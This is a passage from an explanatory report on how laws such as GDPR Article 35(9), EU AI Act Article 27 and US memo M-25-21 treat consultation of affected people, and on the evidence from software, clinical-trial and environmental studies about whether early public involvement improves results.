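Of the cases here, the pilots come closest to showing whether a toolkit changes decisions. San José changed its plans after a newspaper story, Kwanele made no formal changes during its assessment, and ECNL reports influence on several Discord products. All three organisations had agreed to take part, so a reluctant one would probably change less. The cases suggest that the meetings reliably bring out problems, and that the response depends on the organisation's leaders and who is scrutinising them.

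A department can check with little effort how the sessions affected its project. Before the first session, staff write down what they plan to buy, what it will predict and who will see the results. Six months later, someone outside the team compares those notes with the contract and asks the tenants' groups which differences came from them.

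## What do laws and official assessments require?

Toolkits are voluntary, but some laws require organisations to carry out assessments. Most of these laws require an organisation to write down whom a system might harm. Few require it to speak to those people, and Kaminski and Malgieri know of none that requires it to follow the advice those people give.

### Seeking views "where appropriate"

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, requires organisations that decide why and how to use personal data to complete a data protection impact assessment before starting any use that is likely to be high-risk. Under Article 35(9), they must also seek the views of data subjects (the people whose data they will use) or their representatives, where appropriate.

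Elmqvist and colleagues note that "where appropriate" gives organisations a lot of leeway, since they decide when the duty applies. In 2017, Europe's data protection authorities issued guidelines that limit this leeway a little. Under these guidelines, an organisation should record its reasons if it doesn't ask people for their views, or if it asks and then goes against them. But keeping business plans confidential is an acceptable reason for not asking. The guidelines also suggest that a simple survey can be enough, which Kaminski and Malgieri call "wholly disappointing and inadequate".

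Regulators can fine a company up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking Article 35. But to fine a company for not consulting people, they would have to show that consultation was appropriate, and they don't check every assessment. Companies also don't have to publish their assessments, so people who weren't consulted may never learn that the company considered consulting them.

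The wording also leaves out part of the affected community. A lodger who is not in any of the housing department's records is not a data subject, even though the ranking affects when an inspector checks the lodger's boiler.

Elmqvist and colleagues still see an opportunity in this underused paragraph, because regulators could interpret it more broadly without a new law. For example, regulators could state that consultation is always appropriate when a public body scores people who claim benefits.

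### The AI Act's rights assessment

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds a second assessment. *Article 27* applies to most "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes AI for deciding who gets public benefits. Public bodies and private providers of public services must assess the effect on people's fundamental rights, such as privacy and non-discrimination, before they first use such a system. Companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance must do the same. The deployer has to describe:

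- the process in which it will use the system
- how long and how often it will use it
- the groups of people the system is likely to affect
- the specific risks of harm to them
- how people will oversee the system
- what the deployer will do if the harm happens, including how people can complain.

A deployer can complete this list without meeting anyone from the groups it names. Involvement comes up only in recital 96, which says that deployers, particularly in the public sector, "could" involve representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations. Recitals are part of the Act's introduction and help to explain its articles, but they create no duties.

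The European Parliament's 2023 version of the AI Act would have required deployers to seek input from representatives of affected people and to allow six weeks for replies. Kaminski and Malgieri note that it exempted small and medium-sized companies because of the cost. The requirement was dropped during negotiations with the member states.

Once the assessment is finished, the deployer sends the results to a national regulator, but Article 27 doesn't require it to wait for approval. As adopted in 2024, the Act also requires public authorities to enter a summary of the findings in an EU database, most of which is public. The Act's list of EU-wide fines covers several other duties of deployers but leaves out Article 27, so the penalty for skipping the assessment depends on national law.

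### The 2026 amendment and the missing template

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. The amendment took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) gives the final vote as 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, and describes the aim as helping companies comply while keeping the law's main provisions.

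Deployers now have until 2 December 2027 to comply with Article 27, 16 months longer than before. Because the duty applies to a system's first use, a city that starts using its software in November 2027 won't have to assess it beforehand.

The amendment also changed how the two EU assessments relate to each other. Under the old wording, the rights assessment had to "complement" the data protection assessment. A deployer may now refer to the relevant parts of the data protection assessment or copy them into the rights assessment. This will save staff from describing the same database twice, but it also makes it easy to carry over a decision not to consult anyone.

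The official template that deployers will have to use for fundamental rights impact assessments is still a draft. The European Commission announced it on 16 November 2026 and invited comments until 15 January 2027 (*Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*). The Commission's AI Office wrote the draft with input from the EU's rights agency, and it follows the structure of Article 27. The comment period is a step toward the meaningful public consultation that ENNHRI (2025), the network of Europe's national human rights institutions, had requested. The Commission also invited deployers to test the draft on their own systems, but its announcement includes no similar invitation to the people those systems affect.

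A template can't make consultation compulsory when the article doesn't, but it could include a question about whom the deployer consulted, with space to explain why if it consulted no one.

### One city, two assessments and no claimants

Suppose a city in the EU plans to start using software in 2028 to score housing benefit claims for fraud risk. The table shows how both assessments would apply to the project.

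| Step | What the city must do | How it can lawfully leave claimants out |
|---|---|---|
| Buying the software | Neither assessment has to be finished yet | Choose the product first and assess it later |
| Classifying it | Find out whether it counts as high-risk AI | If it doesn't, Article 27 no longer applies |
| Data protection assessment | Seek claimants' views where appropriate | Record a reason for not asking, or send a short survey |
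| Rights assessment | Name the affected groups and the risks to them | Have staff fill it in, or rely on the vendor's assessment of a similar case |
| Notification | Send the results to the regulator | No claimant has to see the form |
| Use | Update the assessment when something changes | The city judges whether anything has changed |

The EU AI Act defines an AI system partly by its ability to infer outputs from the data it receives. Michigan's fraud software used a fixed series of if-then rules, so a European copy of it might not count as AI under the Act, although the GDPR would still apply. *Assessing high-risk artificial intelligence*, an interview study by the EU rights agency (FRA), similarly warns that the Act's broad definitions could create loopholes.

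At the data protection step, the city may have a fair reason to keep secret exactly what raises a fraud score, because people who knew could avoid it. But that reason doesn't cover rules such as what happens when someone doesn't return a questionnaire, and claimants could still discuss those.

Claimants do get some individual rights later. If a computer alone makes a decision with serious effects, the GDPR generally lets the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. By then, the city may already have stopped the payments.

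A single document can cover both assessments. The *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, from a Catalan network for data protection officers, is 64 pages long and includes "Opinion of data subjects" under the data protection heading. A city that used a form like this without seeking those opinions would at least have to leave that section visibly blank.

### Canada, the Netherlands and the Council of Europe

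Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment applies to federal departments that use automated systems to make or support administrative decisions. Under official guidance, departments are to complete it at the start of the design phase and again before launch, and they must publish the final results online. The assessment is a questionnaire of more than 100 questions that places each system on one of four levels, with stricter requirements at higher levels.

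Several of the tool's questions are about consultation. Favourable answers add to a mitigation score, and if that score reaches 80% of the maximum, the tool takes 15% off the system's impact score. A system just inside the third level could therefore drop to the second. Departments can earn the same points for consulting whether or not the consultation changed anything. A department can also answer that it consulted nobody and still launch the system.

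The Dutch human-rights assessment, known as IAMA, is a guide for discussions within a public body. Researchers at Utrecht University wrote it for the interior ministry in 2021. Teams discuss why they want an algorithm, what data and methods it will use, how staff will act on its results and which rights it affects. Since the purpose comes first, a team can start before choosing a product. The guide lists interest groups and citizens' panels as possible participants but leaves the choice to the team. In 2022 the Dutch parliament passed a motion calling for a compulsory assessment, but a motion doesn't create a legal duty by itself.

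*The State of the Practice in Privacy Impact Assessments* (2026), a study of privacy professionals, mentions five participants who had already carried out a fundamental rights assessment. Two had used the Dutch guide. One participant valued bringing together people with different perspectives to identify risks.

In November 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted HUDERIA, a method that covers the risks AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Its four parts are analysing the context, engaging stakeholders, assessing the risks and planning how to reduce them. The method is guidance that governments may adopt or adapt. It supports the Council's treaty on AI, which binds only the countries that ratify it. Kaminski and Malgieri report that the treaty calls for the perspectives of people whose rights may be affected, but only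 "where appropriate".

### The United States

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. It recommends that companies consult communities a system might affect, depending on how risky the system is, and give them ways to report problems and appeal results.

Its wording also became weaker during drafting. Kaminski and Malgieri found that an earlier draft called for "external stakeholder feedback" on a system's effects on individuals and society, while the final version refers to feedback from people "external to the team", who could be colleagues in the same organization.

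Federal agencies have stricter rules. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, since rescinded, encouraged agencies to engage with community and civil rights organisations when they used AI to distribute benefits. In April 2025 the White House budget office issued a memo, M-25-21, on "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to introduce minimum practices, including testing, an impact assessment, human oversight and a way to appeal. They must also seek feedback from a system's users and the public where appropriate.

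An agency that can't meet the minimum practices must stop using the system, which is a stronger consequence than anything in Article 27. But its chief AI officer can waive a practice in writing. The memo doesn't apply to state governments, so it wouldn't have bound Michigan's unemployment agency.

| Instrument | Who must act, and when | Involving affected people | What the public can see | If ignored |
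|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 35(9) | Organisations planning high-risk uses of personal data, before they start | Required where appropriate | Nothing, unless the organisation publishes it | Fines |
| AI Act, Article 27 | Public bodies, providers of public services and some financial firms, before first use, from December 2027 | Encouraged | A summary, for most public authorities | Depends on national law |
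| HUDERIA | Nobody, unless a government adopts it | Recommended as a separate stage | No rule | Nothing |
| Canada's assessment | Federal departments, before launch | Encouraged through the score | The final results | The government's Treasury Board decides |
| Dutch assessment | Public bodies that choose it, ideally before design | Suggested | No general rule | Usually nothing |
| NIST's framework | Nobody | Recommended | No rule | Nothing |
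| US memo M-25-21 | Federal agencies, before using high-impact AI | Required where appropriate | A list of AI uses and a summary of waivers | The agency must stop using the system |

### Why these provisions are soft

Kaminski and Malgieri attribute the pattern to the different aims of the rules' supporters. Campaigners wanted communities to govern the technology used on them. Companies and many regulators preferred a system in which each organisation finds and manages its own risks. Both groups could support "stakeholder participation", so it entered the law, but mostly as one of several ways to manage risk. An organisation that manages its own risks can also decide how much consultation those risks require, and none of these rules lets the people consulted reject the technology.

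The drafting history fits this account. NIST's wording became vaguer, and the EU dropped a duty to consult that Parliament had proposed. In California, a 2023 discussion draft of privacy rules would have required businesses that hadn't consulted outsiders about certain uses of AI to explain why. The version proposed in November 2024 said only that a risk assessment "may involve" outsiders. The drafts don't show who asked for each change, so the reasons could include lobbying, worries about cost or doubts about whether the duty would work.

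Some laws set firmer rules for narrower purposes. Washington State and Colorado have laws on state agencies' use of facial recognition. Before using it, an agency must accept public comments, hold at least three community meetings and consider the issues people raise, though it can still go ahead despite objections. It must also report on the possible effects on marginalised communities. Colorado defines a "disproportionately impacted community" partly by whether more than 40% of an area's households have low incomes, belong to a minority or struggle with housing costs.

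### How to give them force

A duty to consult is the obvious starting point, and Kaminski and Malgieri think lawmakers could most easily impose it on government. For private companies they expect more resistance, so they also propose measures that would make ignoring people harder:

- A company that consults nobody has to explain why.
- A company that overrides an objection has to record this and report it to the regulator.
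- A set number of objections leads to closer inspection, or even a ban or recall.
- Affected people can veto some uses of a technology.

The second measure resembles part of the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a 2022 bill that the US Congress didn't pass, which would have made companies document which recommendations they rejected and why. This seems the best place to start, because it requires little and doesn't change who makes the final decision. If the invented city had to report that claimants objected to treating silence as fraud, a regulator or journalist would know what to ask about when the first wrongful accusations appeared. The record would need to be public, or at least available to the people who objected.

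A veto is harder to design. Housing benefit claimants might reasonably want to veto a fraud score, but the few committing fraud might want to veto it too, and taxpayers could say the score also affects them. Kaminski and Malgieri acknowledge that stakeholders will disagree, but they refer readers to existing research on joint decisions and don't settle whose veto would count.

They consider capacity equally important, meaning the money, information and expert help that people need to take part. None of the laws they studied provides funding for this. They suggest public funding, possibly from fines or a tax on technology companies, because a group may find it harder to oppose a company that pays it. They also want participants to have access to neutral experts. In the city's case, an independent analyst could spend a day explaining to claimants what a fraud score can and can't predict.

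Kaminski and Malgieri also want affected people to influence general policy, so that they don't have to repeat themselves in every project. One way to do this is through the AI Act's Advisory Forum, which advises on how to apply the law. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that on 16 November the forum elected one co-chair for non-commercial interests, from the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, and one for commercial interests, from a Portuguese analytics company. The Act requires members to have recognised expertise in AI. Kaminski and Malgieri worry that this favours policy specialists over people who have lived with a system's decisions.

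One proposal would treat affected people as "rights-holders" who can challenge a system itself as a group, rather than only their individual results. At present, a thousand wrongly accused claimants can each contest their own score and win, while the city keeps using the same software.

### A participatory version of the EU assessment

In *Proposing PaFRIA*, Ullstein, Hohendanner and colleagues in Munich (2026) try to show how a deployer could follow recital 96. They present a rights assessment that covers the duties in Article 27 and involves stakeholders. They revised it over several rounds with deployers, people affected as users, and experts. During these rounds they found six groups of tensions, which they turned into principles for designing such an assessment.

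PaFRIA makes it harder for a deployer to argue that nobody knows how to involve people while complying with the Act. But although participants helped design the assessment, the team's summary describes no use of it on a real system under a deadline. The participants were also the people who would use the system or the form. For a benefits system, the team would need to include claimants who do not use the software.

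The team designed PaFRIA before an official template existed, for the original deadline of August 2026. Deployers will have to submit the Commission's form once it is final, so PaFRIA is most likely to be useful as a way to prepare the answers for that form. A city could hold PaFRIA's sessions with claimants first, then copy what it learned into the form's sections on affected groups and risks. The Commission is still taking comments, so it could also add a place in the form for those findings.

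### The case against compulsory participation

The first objection to a duty to consult is its cost. Kaminski and Malgieri accept that strict rules could overwhelm small companies and favour large competitors that can afford a consultation department. This is a good argument for exempting small firms that sell low-risk products, but a much weaker one for exempting a city whose decisions determine whether people can pay their rent, because a few meetings would cost very little compared with the errors in Michigan.

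Consultation also takes time from the people consulted. If 200 cities each invited the same national disability charity to one half-day session a year, attending them all would take 100 working days. Under the AI Act alone, such groups might want to follow the Advisory Forum, the bodies that write technical standards and several national regulators. Better-funded groups could keep up and end up speaking for everyone else.

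Article 27 partly solves this by letting a deployer rely on an earlier assessment of a similar case. A city could use this to avoid consulting its own claimants. But 20 cities buying the same software could also share the cost of one thorough assessment that involves claimants, and then each hold a short session on local differences.

Delay matters more for some systems than others. Parliament's six weeks would have been a small part of most public purchases, which take months. In a flood or an epidemic, six weeks could be too long, so a duty to consult would need an emergency exception that requires consultation soon afterwards and has an end date.

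Both sides worry about box-ticking. CECU's *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT* (2025), a report from a Spanish consumer federation, warns that assessments without clear rules on public input could feed a "tick box culture". ECNL's *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* (2025) also warns against reducing them to a checklist. Yet a compulsory meeting can become a formality too. A city could hold one at 2 p.m. on a Tuesday, record that three people came, and submit the form. Kaminski and Malgieri offer some support for this concern, citing a national study that casts doubt on the usefulness of many police advisory boards in the United States.

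A duty to consult can guarantee that a meeting takes place, but it can't make staff listen. A published record of objections and replies would at least show when staff haven't listened.

Regulators' limited capacity may be the hardest problem. Suppose a national authority receives 2,000 rights assessments a year and spends one day on each. At 220 working days per person, it would need about nine full-time staff for this work alone. Checking whether each consultation was genuine would take longer, because an official would have to speak to some of the people who attended.

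Kaminski and Malgieri see a role for affected groups in checking assessments. A tenants' union may notice a false statement in the city's assessment sooner than an official in the capital, but only if the union can read it. A regulator short of staff therefore has a strong reason to want assessments published. It also needs a simple way to receive complaints about them.

On balance, the objections are reasons to limit a duty to consult rather than reject it. The law could require public bodies to consult before using AI to grant, refuse or recover benefits, or to make other decisions people can't avoid. Most private companies would only have to explain why if they didn't consult. This would leave many systems uncovered, but regulators and civil society groups could probably monitor compliance.

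### Do duties on deployers come too late?

*Governing AI Through Assessment* (Masai, Carta and Arnaldi) describes the promise of the EU's rights assessment as bringing fundamental rights into the AI development cycle. But the duty to carry it out falls on deployers, who often buy a finished product and must rely partly on the vendor's information to describe its risks.

One of the privacy professionals in *The State of the Practice in Privacy Impact Assessments* described a "power imbalance" between the organizations that deploy a system and the companies that build it. Deployers have to carry out the assessment but may be unable to fix a risk it finds if a more powerful company built the system. For example, a small city that dislikes the target of a product sold across Europe can ask the vendor to change it, but the vendor can refuse.

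The AI Act's provisions on participation in design are weak, since they only encourage voluntary codes of conduct under which developers would involve civil society groups, trade unions and consumer organisations. The GDPR can apply earlier. The 2017 guidelines recommend starting the assessment as early as practicable in the design, and a vendor that trains its model on personal data may have to do its own assessment. Even then, the data subjects would be the people in the training data, who may not live in or near the city.

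The deployer's assessment still comes early enough to change the choices the deployer controls. Michigan's agency drafted its own questionnaire and could decide whether a person checked fraud notices before they were sent. An assessment before first use that included claimants could have changed both the questionnaire and that decision. It would have come too late to change what a vendor had trained a model to predict, though the agency could still have refused to use the model.

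Refusing a system is much easier before the contract is signed. A law could require a draft assessment before a public body invites bids and a final one before first use, similar to Canada's two rounds of assessment. The EU city is already free to meet claimants before it writes the tender.

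## Does involving people early improve results?

The European city could meet claimants before it writes its tender simply because people should have a say in decisions that affect them. Crocker, Ricci-Cabello and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of patient and public involvement on enrolment and retention*, call this the moral argument for involving patients in medical research, and distinguish it from the consequentialist argument that involvement makes the research better. Only the consequentialist argument depends on evidence about results. The evidence that involvement helps is modest, and hardly any of it tests whether starting early helps more.

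### Five kinds of result

"Better results" can mean at least five things, and a project can improve on one while getting worse on another.

| Result | A question about the inspection tool | A measure that could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Design change | Did tenants change the target, the data or the decision to buy? | The number of suggestions staff accepted |
| Technical performance | Does the tool find more of the serious faults? | Accuracy on old inspection records |
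| Fairness | Do equally dangerous homes wait equally long in every district? | The average wait across the city |
| Uptake | Do inspectors follow the ranking, and do tenants report faults? | Attendance at the launch |
| Perceived legitimacy | Do people low on the list accept how the city decides? | Satisfaction among the tenants on the panel |

Staff could accept 40 suggestions about the wording of letters and still build a tool that predicts the wrong thing. Tenants may also see a department as more legitimate because it invited them to a well-run meeting, even if the tool stays the same. A department engaged in participation-washing would hope for that result, so a study that measures only satisfaction can't show whether participants had any influence.

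### What a fair test needs

The effect of involving people is hard to measure, mainly because organisations choose whether to do it. Suppose 200 housing departments each run one software project, and half the departments are well run. Well-run departments succeed 80% of the time and badly run ones 40%, whether or not they involve tenants. If 75 of the well-run departments involve tenants but only 25 of the badly run ones do, 70 of the 100 projects with tenants will succeed (60 + 10), compared with 50 of the 100 without them (20 + 30). A researcher comparing the two groups would find a 20-point advantage for involving tenants, even though it had no effect. Involvement can also look less effective than it is if departments involve tenants only in their most disputed projects.

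Deciding by lottery which projects involve tenants would remove this bias on average. To find out whether timing matters, researchers would need at least three groups of projects: one where tenants join before the tender, one where they join once there is a prototype, and one where they don't take part. The early and late groups would need the same number of meetings, or nobody could tell whether the timing or the extra effort made the difference. Someone outside the project would need to measure the results after the tool had been in use for about a year.

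Such a test would also have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 50% to 70% at the usual level of statistical significance, it would need about 93 projects in each of three groups, or roughly 280 in all. Few agencies buy similar systems at the same time, and most directors would not let random assignment decide whether they consult the public.

### What reviews of software projects found

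Researchers have studied user involvement most often in ordinary business software. He and King (2008), in *The Role of User Participation in Information Systems Development*, combined 82 studies and judged participation "minimally-to-moderately beneficial". It affected users' attitudes and behaviour more than productivity. He and King suggest that much of the effect on attitudes may come from academics' and consultants' emphasis on participation. People who have often heard that good projects involve users may think well of a project because it involved them.

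Hwang and Thorn's *The effect of user engagement on system success*, an earlier analysis of 25 studies, found a moderate positive correlation between participation and several measures of success, including system quality and use.

*A Systematic Review on the Relationship between User Involvement and System Success* (Bano and Zowghi, 2014) counted the results of 87 studies published between 1980 and 2012. Of these, 52 found that user involvement contributed to success, 12 found that it did harm, and 23 were uncertain. The count can't show how much involvement helps, because it gives a small benefit in a small survey the same weight as a large benefit in a large one.

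The count also depends on how reviewers interpret the studies. An earlier version of the review, *User involvement in software development and system success*, classed 59 of its 87 studies as positive, seven as negative and 21 as uncertain. If these were the same 87 studies, at least seven lost their positive label in the later version. Most studies are positive in both versions.

Two features of these studies probably make involvement look more effective than it is. More than half were surveys; Bano and Zowghi found that researchers most often measured success by users' satisfaction. When the same person reports both how much influence they had and how much they like the system, one answer can affect the other. For example, a clerk who likes the new software may remember having had more say in it than they did.

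Publication bias may also affect the evidence. Bano and Zowghi searched for published papers in English and left out theses, so they would have missed any unpublished study that found no benefit. Researchers who believe in participation may be slow to write up a project in which it achieved nothing.

### Projects that went worse with users on the team

A German study of 29 commercial software projects found that those with more user involvement tended to do worse, the opposite of what most advocates would expect. *Don't underestimate the problems of user centredness in software development projects* (Heinbokel, Sonnentag and colleagues, 1996) followed the projects over time. In eight, a user representative belonged to the development team. In 11 others, at least a third of the team dealt with users, and in the remaining 10 only a few people had occasional contact with them.

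The researchers questioned the teams, then returned six to 12 months later to ask how the projects had gone. The correlation between participation and overall success was −0.47, on a scale where −1 is a perfect negative relationship and 0 is none. Projects with more participation also scored lower on innovation, flexibility and team effectiveness. The main calculation included only about 25 projects, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.1 to −0.7. The study therefore gives better evidence that the relationship is negative than of how strong it is.

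Interviews suggested some reasons. As users learned more about a system, their ideas for it became more ambitious, and they often raised them late. One asked for changes just as the developers wanted to start testing. Another wanted a new style of interface after seeing it in a different product. Some users feared losing their jobs to the software, so they had little reason to help.

Heinbokel and colleagues considered whether projects already in trouble had turned to users for help. They rejected this explanation because nearly 70% of the user representatives had taken part in the early phases. They also found no significant link between participation and a project's size or stage. Both findings are good evidence against the explanation, but neither rules out that clients may have insisted on a representative in projects they already expected to be difficult.

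The bigger limitation is that most of the people who rated the projects had built them. The researchers couldn't compare the products' usefulness, because the products ranged from process control to office administration and many would not be in use for years. If a claimant had delayed Michigan's fraud software by insisting that an unanswered questionnaire doesn't prove fraud, its developers might have rated the project less successful. Heinbokel and colleagues accept that participation may be harder for developers but still better for users.

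Their result therefore contradicts the positive reviews less than it seems to. Users may be happier with a system they helped to shape, while its developers remember the disruption. Neither group's opinion can replace measuring what the system does.

### An experiment that needs repeating

In *Effects of User Participation in Systems Development*, Hunton and Beeler (1997) reported a rare field experiment that followed 516 accounting clerks over 19 months. One group had no say in a new accounting application, one could give opinions but not influence the decision, and one could influence it.

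Clerks who could only give opinions developed a better attitude to the system than clerks with no voice, but their performance didn't improve significantly more. Clerks with real influence improved most in both attitude and performance. *Effects of the User Participation Process and Task Meaningfulness*, a second experiment Hunton worked on, also found that satisfaction and performance rose as people gained more say.

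There is serious reason to doubt these results. Retraction Watch, a website that tracks withdrawn research, reports that a 2014 investigation by Bentley University, Hunton's former employer, found Hunton guilty of misconduct. The site had counted 37 retractions. Accounting Today's *American Accounting Association Retracts Articles By Professor Accused of Misconduct* reports that the association withdrew 25 articles dating from 1996 to 2013, a period that includes both experiments. If the results are sound, they are a strong argument against mere consultation, which would please people without helping them do anything better.

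Neither report lists the two experiments as retracted, and the university's investigation covered Hunton's years on its staff. Even so, relying on the experiments would be unwise until an independent team has repeated them. He and King's finding that participation affects attitudes more than productivity fits the same pattern, but it doesn't show that a lack of influence is the reason.

### Patients and clinical trials

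Medical researchers can test the effect of involvement better, because a clinical trial may invite thousands of people and can vary the invitations at random. Crocker and colleagues found 26 studies that compared trial enrolment with and without patient or public involvement. Their main analysis combined the seven randomised studies with usable data.

In those seven studies, involvement raised the odds of enrolling by 16%. For a trial that invites 1,000 people and usually enrols 100, that means about 14 more, with a plausible range of one to 30. People had mostly helped to write or present information for patients. For a trial on preventing falls, for example, 30 members of the public tested the information sheet. Professional designers or other specialists often contributed too, so patient involvement may not explain the whole increase.

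When Crocker and colleagues added 12 non-randomised studies, the odds ratio rose to 1.87. In the same trial, that would mean about 72 extra people instead of 14. All 12 studies had a serious or critical risk of bias, which probably explains part of the increase. But some of it may be real, because those studies also tested more ambitious involvement, such as community members running their own recruitment.

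The results of that kind of involvement varied widely. In one study, Catholic church partners proposed and helped to run a recruitment campaign for a diabetes prevention trial among Mexican Americans, and the odds of enrolling were 13 times as high as with the researchers' own methods. In another, churches and other faith organisations tried to recruit African Americans with diabetes, but did worse than the health system. Its researchers thought people might not want their congregation to know about their illness. Neither study was randomised, but they suggest that a tenants' association, for example, may be the best channel for a housing department to share news about inspections but the wrong one for asking who is behind on rent.

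Who took part also seemed to matter. The odds ratio was 3.14 when at least one of the people involved had lived with the condition and 1.07 when none had. This is a reason to invite tenants who have spent a winter without heating as well as residents in general. But the comparison relies heavily on the weaker studies, and Crocker and colleagues advise caution because the two sets of studies may have differed in other ways.

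Crocker and colleagues also tested whether small studies reported larger effects than big ones, a pattern that publication bias often produces. They found no sign of it, but the main analysis had only eight comparisons, so the test could easily have missed it. There was too little evidence to tell whether involvement made people more or less likely to stay in a trial.

### Does it help to say that the public took part?

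Organisations often hope that people will trust a decision more if they hear that others like them helped to make it. Hughes-Morley, Hann and colleagues (2016), in *The impact of advertising patient and public involvement on trial recruitment*, tested this in a trial for people with severe mental illness. Patients and carers had helped to design the trial, and a leaflet advertised their involvement to potential participants.

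Ten patients with severe mental illness and two carers helped create the leaflet at a workshop with researchers and others, where small groups designed leaflets and voted on them. In the final version, a patient and a carer explained in their own words why the study mattered to them.

The researchers randomly divided 34 community mental health teams into two groups. Patients of teams in one group received the leaflet with their invitation, while patients of the other teams received only the invitation. Of the 8,182 people invited, 4% of those sent the leaflet enrolled, compared with 5.3% of the others. After adjustment, the odds ratio for enrolment was 0.75, with a plausible range from 0.53 to 1.07. The leaflet may have reduced enrolment substantially or made little difference, but a large benefit is unlikely.

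Both groups were invited to join the same trial, so the experiment can't show whether patients had improved its design. Enrolment is also an imperfect measure of legitimacy, because someone can approve of a study but not have time to join it. Still, going by this result, a line at the top of a letter saying "designed with tenants" probably won't persuade many people to accept a low place on the inspection list.

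### Environmental decisions

Environmental disputes are more like public-sector AI, because in both, agencies make technical decisions that affect groups with opposing interests. Beierle and Cayford (2002), in *Democracy in Practice*, scored 239 published American cases of public participation on goals such as improving decisions, resolving conflict and building trust. Intensive processes, in which a group worked through a problem together, tended to do best. A responsive agency and motivated participants also made success more likely.

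All 239 cases involved the public, so the study compares kinds of participation and can't show what would have happened without any. The selection problem also applies here, because a responsive agency may make better decisions anyway. In 2008 the US National Research Council reviewed the wider research in *Public Participation in Environmental Assessment and Decision Making* and concluded that participation improves the quality and legitimacy of decisions when agencies do it well. But an agency can't know in advance that it will run its own process well.

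### Comparisons of AI systems

No published study seems to have followed two versions of the same AI system after launch, one built with a community's early involvement and one without. Survey experiments that vary only whether people are told the public helped shape an algorithm also seem to be scarce.

Anthropic's comparison of two models with different constitutions, described earlier, comes closest to a controlled test, though the public joined only after the company had decided to build a chatbot. The public's model showed less bias in the test, but Deep Ganguli of Anthropic acknowledged that outside validation of this result would be valuable, at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025). The test also compared only one set of public principles with one set written by the company, so it can't show that public principles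 generally lead to less bias.

At the same workshop, Tawanna Dillahunt of the University of Michigan said that teams are much more likely to anticipate harms if they involve community members early. The claim is plausible, and Dillahunt has worked with communities in this way, but the published summary includes no comparison to support it. No one tested the food charity's voting system against a formula written without participants, either.

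A few studies compare ways of involving people. In *Better Together?*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) asked 43 people to consider an algorithm that Austria's employment agency had planned to use to score job-seekers' chances of finding work. The agency had put it on hold in 2021 without ever using it. Twelve people worked alone and the rest in eight groups, all with the same set of explanations.

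People working alone studied the explanations in more depth and did better on the tasks. Groups developed a shared understanding and found arguments for and against using the system, while those working alone missed having others to talk to. This suggests giving members of a tenants' panel time alone with the material before they meet. The study doesn't show whether either method would have led to a better algorithm, because the system was already designed and nobody rebuilt it.

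### How far the other fields apply

The research on patient information probably applies best to the parts of an AI project that people read. A benefits agency could send half its claimants a questionnaire drafted by staff and the other half a version revised by claimants, then count the replies. An effect as large as the one in clinical trials would be worth having if failing to reply could lead to a finding of fraud. This test wouldn't show whether claimants can help choose what a model predicts.

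Results from business software are harder to apply to AI systems. They mostly concern users, often employees learning a tool for their own job, while the people an AI system scores may never see it. A claimant's knowledge of why people stop opening letters may be more useful to a design team than a clerk's knowledge of how the office works, but the claimant has less power to make a developer listen. Bano and Zowghi found hardly any studies of how projects choose which users to involve, so this research offers little help in deciding which claimants to invite.

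Some of the German projects' difficulties may be smaller today. Software teams now release updates far more often than they did in the 1990s, so a late request should disrupt them less. But changing a trained model's target late in a project can still mean collecting new data and repeating every test. People also still fear losing a job or a benefit, and those who expect a system to hurt them may reasonably want to delay it.

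Measures of success in clinical trials don't always transfer to AI and data projects. Enrolment gives some indication of whether patients accept a trial, because they can decline to join. Claimants can't decline a fraud score, so 100% "uptake" would show only that the agency had scored them all.

### The evidence on starting early

Many researchers recommend involving users at the start of a software project, when the team works out requirements. Bano and Zowghi looked for studies that compared phases and found no convincing evidence that any phase was best. They still suggest that involvement at the requirements stage seems most effective for some purposes, such as understanding what users need, and involvement in design and implementation for others, such as giving workers a say. This judgment is sensible, but the studies didn't test it. Bano and Zowghi also write in *Users' involvement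 in requirements engineering and system success* that researchers have paid little attention to which phase benefits most.

The medical evidence has a similar gap. Crocker and colleagues compared patient involvement in planning recruitment, writing information for patients and recruiting participants directly, and found no significant difference. All three happen after someone has decided what the trial will study. Crocker and colleagues found no study that measured how involving patients in the trial's question or design affected enrolment or retention. They think the benefit could be larger at that stage, because patients could influence much more than the wording of a leaflet. Nobody has shown this, and they note that early involvement is hard to study by random assignment.

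The strongest evidence is unrepresentative because it covers the kinds of involvement that are easiest to randomise. Researchers can easily randomise who receives a revised information sheet, because the rest of the trial stays the same. It is harder to randomise whether patients help choose the research question, because a different question leads to a trial with different patients and a different measure of success. The inspection tool presents the same problem. If tenants persuade the city to look for people who suffer without complaining, its results can't be compared with those of a city that predicts housing code violations, and if they persuade it to hire four inspectors instead, there is no tool to test.

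A gain of 14 patients per 1,000 invitations is therefore a poor guide to what early involvement could achieve. It could prevent a mistake as large as Michigan's, or it could take a year of meetings and leave the product unchanged. The German projects are a reason not to assume the better outcome, because the disputes arose even though most of the user representatives had been involved from the early phases.

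## What happened in projects where communities were involved?

Unlike averages, a well-documented project can show how one person's objection influences a system, or why it fails to. The four projects here gave outsiders very different amounts of power, and the people closest to the problem helped define the task in only one.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker decides whether the application looks suspicious. If it does, investigators can request bank records, summon the applicant and sometimes visit their home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model that would flag suspicious applications in place of the caseworker.

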